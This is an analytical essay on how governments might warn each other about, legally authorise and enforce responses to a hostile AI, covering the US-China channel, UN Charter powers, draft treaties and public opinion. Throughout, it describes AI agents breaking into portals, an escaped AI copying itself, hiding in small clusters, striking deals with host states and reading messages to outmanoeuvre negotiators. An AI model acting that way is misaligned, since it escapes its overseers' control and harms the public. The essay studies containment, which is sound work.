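On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't answer these basic questions, and neither government has published a list of the data a warning should contain.

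Specialists have suggested different triggers for a warning. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Break-ins like those at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal would require a warning under Triolo's trigger if they crossed between the two countries, but probably not under Chan's.

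The lower threshold would give earlier warnings, but governments would have to reveal more about their companies' failures and their own weaknesses. Frequent minor alerts might also lead officials to ignore a serious one. The higher threshold would protect secrets better, but an AI quietly copying itself might cause no visible harm until it was too late to contain. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the talks to AFP, asked whether the theft of a model would count as an incident. If it did, the victim might have to report the theft to the government it suspected.

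### States outside the channel

Only the United States and China belong to the new channel, so Australia would have no right to a warning through it if an American agent entered another of its portals. Russia is also excluded, although a hostile AI could give Moscow the same false evidence of an attack that the channel is meant to help Washington and Beijing dismiss. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin talked for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November, mainly about nuclear weapons, and said almost nothing about AI, according to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump không thu được nhiều từ cuộc gặp*.

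Middle powers, countries with some influence but without the leading AI companies, have mostly proposed wider rules and shared expertise. The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which cites the South China Morning Post. John Gong, an economist in Beijing, said European countries lack the capital, staff and energy to lead in building advanced AI but don't want to be left out of decisions about it.

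The Netherlands has more leverage than most such countries because it is home to ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips. Its foreign minister insisted that export controls were a Dutch decision and opposed an American bill to tighten them. Even so, Dutch efforts show how hard it is to bring in the strongest states. In 2023, the Netherlands hosted the first of a series of summits on military AI. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not.

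Other states have worked through technical bodies. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea helped found an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The United States joined them, but China did not. The members test models together, which could help them agree on evidence in a crisis. However, the network was not set up to issue emergency warnings.

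China has courted developing countries with a different offer. Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, and warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This would give more countries their own capable models and so increase the number of governments whose help might be needed to contain an AI, but it would not connect those governments to the warning line.

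The United States opposes most attempts to widen the arrangement. It has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation". As a modest alternative, Washington and Beijing could warn any other state whose systems an AI had entered. This would not require a new world body, and Australia would clearly have benefited from such a warning.

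### Whether the channel is a real first step

Supporters of the channel mostly make limited claims for it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche called a hotline potentially "a step in the right direction". He had in mind a case where AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and neither government knew how to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Players in RAND's exercise wanted a line to Beijing for much the same reason.

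An example with invented numbers shows when a warning would help. Suppose an American AI agent gets into China's power grid, and Beijing discovers it and thinks a deliberate attack and an accident are equally likely. Washington then calls to say it was an accident. Washington would always say this if it were true, but might also say it 80 per cent of the time if the attack were deliberate. The call should therefore lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack only from 50 to 44 per cent.

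A warning is more convincing if it arrives before Beijing has noticed anything. If an innocent government would warn this early half the time and a guilty one 5 per cent of the time, an early warning lowers the estimated probability of guilt from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. But when a working channel exists, the lack of an early warning raises it to 66 per cent. A government whose companies took 84 days to report an intrusion would often give no early warning because it didn't know about the intrusion itself, so a channel without prompt domestic reporting could make some crises worse.

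Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. Some evidence favors starting small. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, but four months later the two governments had a dialogue.

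Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, accepts that talks could build confidence. But he thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what US-China relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Chan considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If they are right, the channel may be worth having but lead to no larger agreement.

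Remler is more wary of the talks themselves. He wants the United States to approach them with its own interests in mind, and the Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing presents itself as the weaker party to win concessions. This seems a better reason to be cautious about limits on AI development than about a warning line, which requires roughly the same of both sides.

A more serious problem is that officials may not believe the warnings. Frudd reports that Bessent, when announcing the military agreement in an interview, claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". He may have been thinking of criminals who use Chinese models. But agents from an American company had carried out the year's best-known AI break-in. An official who took Bessent's claim literally would start a crisis by suspecting the wrong country.

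The channel also depends on relations that could deteriorate just when it is needed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. The AI dialogue has so far run alongside trade talks, so a quarrel over chips could interrupt it. It also depends heavily on two leaders. In Shenzhen, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump assured Xi that there would be no trouble between them while both stayed in power. Two weeks earlier, Trump's party had lost control of both houses of Congress. Engineers and duty officers who already know their counterparts would be more likely to keep answering the phone after one of those leaders leaves office.

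## Treaties and proposals for authorising and enforcing a joint response

A warning received through an incident channel would not give a government any new right to act abroad. Without a legal basis, closing data centres in other countries, imposing sanctions or using force would be illegal. No treaty deals with a hostile AI, though older treaties cover parts of the problem. Researchers have proposed new agreements since 2025, but the most detailed ones aim to stop anyone from building such a system.

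### Reporting an incident and declaring an emergency

No general treaty obliges a government to tell others that an AI has escaped human control. States accepted such a duty for nuclear accidents after the Chernobyl disaster. In April 1986, the Soviet Union announced the disaster more than two days after the explosion, once a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Its members must report an accident's time, place, likely cause and measured release, and must keep a contact point open at all hours.

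The International Health Regulations, which nearly every country has accepted, also let someone outside the affected state declare an emergency.

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must report | A release that may cross a border and threaten another state's safety | An event that meets two of four tests: serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, likely to lead to limits on travel or trade |
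| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |
| Who declares an international emergency | Nobody | The head of the WHO, on expert advice |
| Penalty for silence | None | None |

The nuclear convention would be easy to copy, and it includes a list of required data, which the new US-China channel lacks. But governments have little reason to hide a large nuclear accident, because radiation drifts across borders and foreign instruments can detect it. A government might expect to be able to keep an escaped AI secret.

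Governments could adapt the four tests from the health regulations and require a report when an AI met two of these conditions: it had entered systems without permission, crossed a border, resisted attempts to stop it, or become able to cause serious harm. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal would have met the first two. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm reports from other sources, and a similar power would be useful if a company or its host state did not disclose an AI incident.

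The power to declare an emergency doesn't guarantee that a body will act quickly or that states will comply. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO declared an emergency only in August, after nearly 1,000 people had died. The WHO's emergency recommendations aren't binding, and no AI body has the authority even to declare an emergency and issue recommendations of that kind.

### What the Security Council could order

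The United Nations (UN) Security Council can order sanctions that every member state must apply, and it can authorise force. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a UN guide to the Council's practice, confirms this requirement. The threat doesn't have to come from a state. In September 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace and security, so it could probably call a hostile AI one too.

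Article 41 of the United Nations Charter allows measures short of force, including the interruption of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". States drafted this list in 1945, but it covers much of what containment would require. The Security Council could order every country to cut its data links with a state that refused to act against the AI. If such measures were inadequate, Article 42 would let the Council authorise military action.

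The greater obstacle is the voting rule in Article 27 of the United Nations Charter. An enforcement decision needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. A state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on enforcement. The United States or China could therefore lawfully veto an order to close its own data centres.

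If each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council independently had a 90 per cent chance of letting a resolution through, the chance that none would veto it would be only 59 per cent. An AI could also block Council action by making a separate deal with one of the five. The General Assembly could still recommend a response but couldn't order states to carry it out.

The UN Security Council can move fast when its permanent members agree. It recognised a right of self-defence the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and within three weeks it had ordered all states to freeze terrorists' money. But it took more than three months to pass its first resolution on COVID-19. While the Council was deciding, any government could disconnect its own country from international communications. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications,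 lets a state suspend international services as long as it immediately notifies the others.

### Acting on another state's territory

Consent would be the simplest legal basis for acting abroad. If a government invited foreign engineers to shut down one of its data centres, the operation wouldn't violate its sovereignty. Without an invitation, the law is much less clear, even for an operation carried out entirely in software.

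*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three groups of legal opinion about intrusions into foreign networks. France and the African Union consider any unauthorised access by a state unlawful. Most Western governments object only if the intrusion causes physical damage, stops systems from working or interferes with government functions. Britain doesn't accept that a separate rule of sovereignty yet exists in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

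Governments developed these views with state hackers in mind, but the views would also apply to a program that pursued a hostile AI across borders and deleted copies of it. The program would break the law as soon as it entered a foreign computer, on the French view. On the common Western view, it might break the law only if it also disabled the computer. Britain might see no violation at all. The governments best able to build such a program may therefore feel freest to use it, while many of the countries it entered would regard it as an attack.

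A state can sometimes justify an otherwise unlawful act as a countermeasure, a response meant to make another state stop breaching international law. Unknowingly hosting copies of an AI probably would not count as a breach, but refusing to act after a warning might. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of other states. Even against a state that breaks this rule, a countermeasure may not involve armed force.

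Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a wider duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They derive it from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. If they are right, a state that ignored a dangerous AI would be breaking the law even before anyone had proved the danger. But lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires in law, so a government accused on this basis would have a serious defence.

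Another possible excuse is necessity, which Kurosaki calls narrow and contested. It requires a grave and imminent peril and no other way to avert it. A visible attack on power grids would meet this test more easily than a hidden copy of the AI. A state also cannot plead necessity if its action would seriously damage another state's essential interests or if it contributed to the danger. The second condition might rule out the country where the AI was built.

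Self-defence would justify stronger measures, including force. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", and the wording doesn't require the attacker to be a state. The International Court of Justice seemed to require a state attacker in 2004 but left the question open in a later case. When the United States bombed Islamic State in Syria in 2014, it argued that a state may act against an armed group if the host government is unwilling or unable to do so. Many governments reject this argument. These disputes all concern groups of people. The case for extending the rule to an AI that had killed thousands would be fairly strong, but military strikes would still hit a country that hadn't attacked anyone.

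### States that shelter the AI

A government might fail to act because it lacked engineers, doubted the evidence or had made a separate deal with the AI. Sanctions would do little about a shortage of engineers, and a government that doubted the evidence might take them as proof that its rivals had invented the threat. Sanctions are best suited to a government that understands the danger but expects to profit from a deal with the AI.

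Because no world government can punish states for breaking a treaty, Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a lasting treaty has to make members better off staying in than leaving. One of his main examples is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members agreed to ban trade in these chemicals, and in some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty.

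In the ten-state example from the theory of free-riding, each member pays 1 for an effort that gives every state a benefit of 0.3. Suppose each member also restricts trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider 0.25 per member and costs the members nothing.

| Other states that have joined | Result of joining | Result of staying out, without trade restrictions | Result of staying out, with trade restrictions |
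|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.45 |

A state always does better outside the agreement if there are no restrictions. With restrictions, it does better to join once three others have joined, and once every state has joined, none wants to leave. The restrictions turn a free-riding problem into an assurance game, in which the main difficulty is getting the first few states to join.

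Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, partly because it restricted trade with non-members. The threat of restrictions was credible because members had their own reason to impose them, which was to stop production from moving abroad. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs of complying.

Cutting data links would be believable for the same reason. It would punish a state that sheltered the AI and help keep the AI out of other countries. But it wouldn't remove the AI from its refuge, so it couldn't complete a weakest-link task by itself. The AI might also replace some of what its host had lost, perhaps by running factories or inventing medicines. Members that depended on the host for something essential, such as advanced chips, might hesitate to cut it off.

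### An agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit how many arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model.

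The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone evading the rules with a small unregistered cluster could pass the lower threshold fairly easily but the upper one only very slowly.

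Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. The draft would therefore also ban some research and enforce the ban through interviews, embedded auditors and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that these restrictions are controversial but think a halt would fail without them.

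Under the draft, a member that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil, much as it could use its veto at the UN. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own checks and forbidding members to obstruct satellites and similar monitoring.

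The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal tries to limit free-riding. Countries that joined would get supervised access to computing power. Those that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and couldn't sell their AI services to members. These restrictions would be hard to escape, at least for some years, because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea dominate the supply chain. The team notes that monitoring outsiders would be a heavy burden for small members, so it wants rich founders to carry most of the early cost.

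Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb a forbidden project, even in a country that had never signed or had withdrawn. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence and argue that the threat may develop so fast that members have to act before an attack. Many lawyers would object, because the UN Charter refers to self-defence when an attack "occurs". Members could promise not to retaliate against each other, but a treaty can't take away the rights of non-members, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't experts in international law.

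A hostile AI would already be trained, so the training limits would come too late. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the proposed limit, but can run on a single H100 chip. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling a dangerous model that already exists would require more invasive limits on running AI as well as training it. The chip register would still be valuable, because governments would know where the largest clusters were and would have inspectors on site. They would know much less about the small clusters where copies of the AI could hide.

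The proposal also has political drawbacks. In a 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up the American lead in AI, could expose secrets to inspectors and might create openings for authoritarian rule. Governments may judge those drawbacks differently once an AI is attacking them, but by then they would have no time to build the register.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

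*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. If one country rushes to build a far superior AI, it may dominate the others or lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten the other countries, so they have reason to sabotage the project first. A government that expects sabotage should hold back. The paper calls this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

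Hendrycks and colleagues propose a sequence of measures that starts with spying and covert tampering, then moves to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or power stations, and finally threats against other targets. To prevent accidents, they want rivals to explain these steps to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspections. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify it. MIRI tries to address the verification problem in its draft, which also relies on force in the end.

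In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens terrible retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage mainly denies a government the benefits of its project. Suppose a project costs 20 and brings 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage only makes the project fail, a government will go ahead unless it thinks rivals have more than an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. If failure also brings a punishment worth 60, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. MAIM therefore needs either very reliable sabotage or threats of wider war.

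Reliable sabotage requires good intelligence about rival projects. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states may struggle to see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. They might act too late for the threat of sabotage to work, or act on false signs and start a war over an ordinary data centre. Sabotage might also only delay a project if its developers kept copies of their work elsewhere.

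Once an AI has escaped, there may be nobody left to deter, because the government of the country where it was built might want to stop it but be unable to. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people might never regain control of a single powerful system let loose. Threats could still influence a state that was sheltering the AI, and cyberweapons prepared against data centres might help destroy the copies inside them. But Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid hardening large data centres against attack, so that rivals can still sabotage them, and a hostile AI could exploit some of the same weaknesses.

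### Texts agreed in advance

Chatham House makes a more modest proposal, that governments draft agreements before a crisis so that they don't have to negotiate from nothing. They would settle the main obligations and technical terms first, and divide the text into modules for different emergencies. Crossing an agreed red line could activate a module. Existing institutions would do as much of the enforcement as possible.

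Chatham House's model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to another group of chemicals. A full American-led draft had existed for years before governments were ready to accept it. This precedent is encouraging for drafting a treaty early, but agreement took seven years from the first proposals in 2009. The draft may have shortened the final negotiations, but governments still had to hold them, and the final version gave different groups of countries different timetables.

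Under Chatham House's plan, governments could also postpone decisions on enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until they approved the final text. This would make drafting much easier, but these questions are the most likely to divide states facing a hostile AI. If the text did not cover who would pay for a shutdown, an island state that depended on foreign servers would still have reason to refuse.

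Prepared texts would be more useful for narrow tasks where governments mostly agree. They could set the format of a warning, the rules for admitting foreign engineers and the evidence needed to identify an attacker. Chatham House suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could host teams of experts for emergencies, starting with allies that already share intelligence. It also wants states to prepare to attribute attacks jointly, as Britain and the European Union did when they blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024. A joint finding by allies might not persuade China, so experts from neutral countries would have to take part.

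This is the only one of the three designs that states could apply directly to an AI already at large. It is also the weakest, because a government that disliked the prepared text could decline to activate it. States could address this by approving some duties in advance and making them automatic. Governments are more likely to accept an automatic duty to share data than one to close their data centres.

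### When one powerful state acts alone

If these arrangements failed, a powerful government might act alone. It could move quickly and keep its plans secret, and everyone would benefit if it succeeded. But it could also harm countries that had no say, and the nuclear detonations in space that RAND examined in 2025 would do so. In 1962, an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. A 1963 treaty, to which the United States still belongs, bans nuclear explosions in space.

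The risk of a mistaken response also grows with the number of states able to act alone, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. Suppose that a drastic measure would do more harm than good, but each of ten governments has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to use it. The chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent. If at least two governments have to agree before any acts, the chance of a mistake falls to about 9 per cent.

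Requiring a second government to agree would also sometimes block a measure that is right. If each of the ten governments had a 30 per cent chance of favouring such a measure, at least one would act 97 per cent of the time, but at least two would agree only 85 per cent of the time. This reduction seems acceptable for measures that could kill large numbers of people abroad, but less so for a limited cyber operation. The requirement would also help less if both governments relied on the same false evidence.

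A state that acted alone could reduce the harm by warning others and promising compensation. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. But damage from a worldwide loss of electronics or internet service would be too large for most governments to repay, so affected countries would have good reason to demand a say beforehand. If refused, they might later be unwilling to help hunt for surviving copies of the AI.

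### National plans and thresholds

A treaty won't help much if the governments that signed it lack the power to carry it out at home. Chatham House recommends emergency laws that, under defined conditions, let officials demand data from companies, restrict their operations and alert other countries. It would subject these powers to courts and public scrutiny. Otherwise a government might use an AI emergency to silence its critics, and citizens who feared this might resist even a justified shutdown.

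China can adapt its general emergency framework to AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe the four phases of its emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues find that existing Chinese measures deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, and preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They also want the authorities and computing companies to watch for AI systems copying themselves.

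Western rules focus on reporting. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours for safety incidents from January 2027. The same break-in could therefore have a different deadline in each place. Reports also go to local authorities, who would have to pass them on for these rules to improve on the 84 days that Australia waited.

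None of these rules specifies when governments should move from investigating an incident to cutting networks, or from cutting networks to using force. China's four levels apply within China, and other countries have no duty to act when Beijing declares the highest one. As with the US-China channel, governments would have to choose between acting early on suspicious behaviour and waiting for visible damage. They could easily compare the proposed thresholds by applying each one to the incidents of 2026 and checking which incidents every government would have treated as an emergency.

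## What publics think and what they could do

Emergency laws can let a government cut off networks, but they can't make people tolerate a shutdown for months. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 found widespread fear of AI in rich Western countries and much more optimism elsewhere. Studies of the COVID-19 pandemic are a better guide than these surveys to what people would give up in an emergency.

### Fear of losing control

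In September 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for the news organisation Politico. More than half in every country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would "destroy humanity", according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Support for pausing AI development ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, while 30 to 40 per cent wanted development to continue.

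These figures depend heavily on people who chose the middle answer. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of American respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The total is 63 per cent, but only 37 per cent without the moderate group. The timing may also have raised the numbers, because interviews began the day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development.

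Other American polls from the same weeks had similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others. Many who fear AI may therefore look for a human culprit first, as the players in RAND's crisis exercise did.

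People in poorer countries are generally more hopeful about AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a June 2026 survey by Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to improve society, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians, while Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic. Loss of human control was among the most common fears overall. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

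People can be both hopeful and fearful about AI. In a survey of 32 countries by Ipsos (2026), people under 35 were the age group most nervous about AI (52 per cent) and also the most excited (56 per cent). Comparisons between countries are uncertain because familiarity with AI varies widely. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question may be clear in one country and confusing in another.

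More than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. The article suggests that some of this enthusiasm may be fear of being left behind, in a population that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Some people may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* found that students at two elite Chinese universities tended to oppose a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems in 2024. Yet 60.7 per cent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, according to the survey's summary. These students may one day work in ministries and laboratories, but they aren't typical of the Chinese public.

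### Trust in governments and support for international rules

The most careful comparison of attitudes to international rules is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at "people's safety against AI harms" or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. This randomization makes it possible to measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

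| Country | Average agreement that "AI requires regulation" (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Leans towards safety | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | International |
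| India | 4.77 | Leans towards safety | International |

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation. International rules had an advantage of only about 3 points, so people seem to care much more about safety than about who makes the rules. The preference for international rules was strongest when the proposals concerned warfare, but it was missing in the two countries whose agreement matters most. About four in ten participants failed a demanding attention check, though excluding them changed the results little.

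In a larger study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70 per cent of respondents thought AI needed regulation, and Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a clear public demand for international law. Such questions don't make respondents choose between international and national rules, so the experiment is probably the better guide to how strongly people feel.

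People trust their own governments to regulate AI more than they trust the United States or China. Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries about this in the first half of 2025. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55 per cent trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, with the highest share in India and the lowest in Greece. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* gives medians of 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Being seen as ahead in AI doesn't bring trust either. In 11 of the 15 countries that Public First surveyed in 2026, a clear majority thought China was more capable than the United States, but The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that China wasn't the most trusted.

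People in most countries would be suspicious of a call from Washington or Beijing to shut down data centres. They would probably find the same request more convincing from their own government, supported by evidence that their country's experts had checked. Even that might not persuade supporters of the opposition. IT-Online reported that 54 per cent of Republicans in the United States trusted their government to regulate AI in 2025, when a Republican was president, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats.

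### Whether worried people would accept costs

People can say that AI is dangerous without giving anything up, and the surveys come closest to testing what they would give up for safety when they ask about falling behind other countries. In the September poll, majorities in several countries found this acceptable if it meant a safer approach. But nearly half of Donald Trump's voters thought the United States should stay ahead of other countries even if that meant taking risks, the Ukrainian site Irtafax reports. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans considered it important for the country to lead in AI, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats.

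People would notice a month without online banking much more than the abstract harm of losing a technological race. Research on climate policy suggests how they might react to that kind of disruption. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) ran an experiment with hypothetical climate treaties in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Support fell as household costs rose. It was higher when more countries took part, when the costs were shared fairly, and when countries that broke the agreement faced a small penalty. If people judge a shutdown in the same way, they will be more willing to endure it when they can see other countries doing so, which would put publics in an assurance game of their own.

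People also do less than they say they will. *Adherence to the Test, Trace, and Isolate System in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) found that 79 per cent of respondents intended to share details of their contacts if they caught COVID-19. Among those who had recently had symptoms, only 43 per cent reported isolating fully and 18 per cent had requested a test. Sharing contacts is a different action from isolating or requesting a test, so these figures give only a rough measure of the gap between intention and behaviour. Still, a government that expected eight in ten citizens to act in support of human control of AI would probably find that fewer did.

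### How publics limit what governments can agree

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators try to reach an agreement with each other at the first level, and at the second, each has to win approval at home from a legislature, interest groups or voters. Putnam calls the agreements that would win approval in a country its win-set. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

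Suppose two states, A and B, must close 100 data centres between them. A's public will accept closing at most 70 at home and B's at most 60, so A must close between 40 and 70. If A's public will instead accept only 45, the range shrinks to between 40 and 45. A's negotiator can then truthfully say that the public won't accept more, so A gets better terms. Putnam took this idea from Thomas Schelling, who observed that a negotiator can gain from having less freedom to make concessions. But if A's public will accept only 35, no agreement is possible, even if both governments want one.

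Negotiators have a reason to exaggerate how difficult their voters are, so the other side may not believe them. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993), a collection of case studies, found that negotiators seldom deliberately limited what they could concede, and rarely gained much when they did. Hard-to-please publics have more clearly prevented agreements than helped negotiators get better terms. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from limits. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year, but never asked the Senate to approve it. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for this kind of failure, in which a government breaks a bargain because it can't get approval at home. Partners who fear this may hold back even if they trust the government.

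A government negotiating with a hostile AI could refuse a demand for computing power more convincingly if its voters would never accept such a deal. However, an AI that could read people's messages might judge public opinion better than the government could and know when the negotiator was bluffing. It could also try to widen the range of deals voters would accept. Putnam noted that foreign pressure sometimes changes opinion at home, which he called reverberation, and an AI could cause it by helping people whom a shutdown had hurt.

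Public approval matters in authoritarian states too. China's government kept strict COVID-19 controls for almost three years without facing an election. In late November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, protests against the controls spread to several cities. The government dropped most of the controls on 7 December. It had other reasons to do so, since the virus was spreading anyway and the economy was suffering. Still, even a powerful state may find it hard to keep people at home indefinitely.

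### Audience costs and the pledge against separate deals

Publics might also make their governments' promises more believable. Fearon (1994) argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* that leaders who make a public threat and then back down suffer audience costs, meaning punishment by their own citizens or supporters. Other governments therefore have more reason to take the threat seriously.

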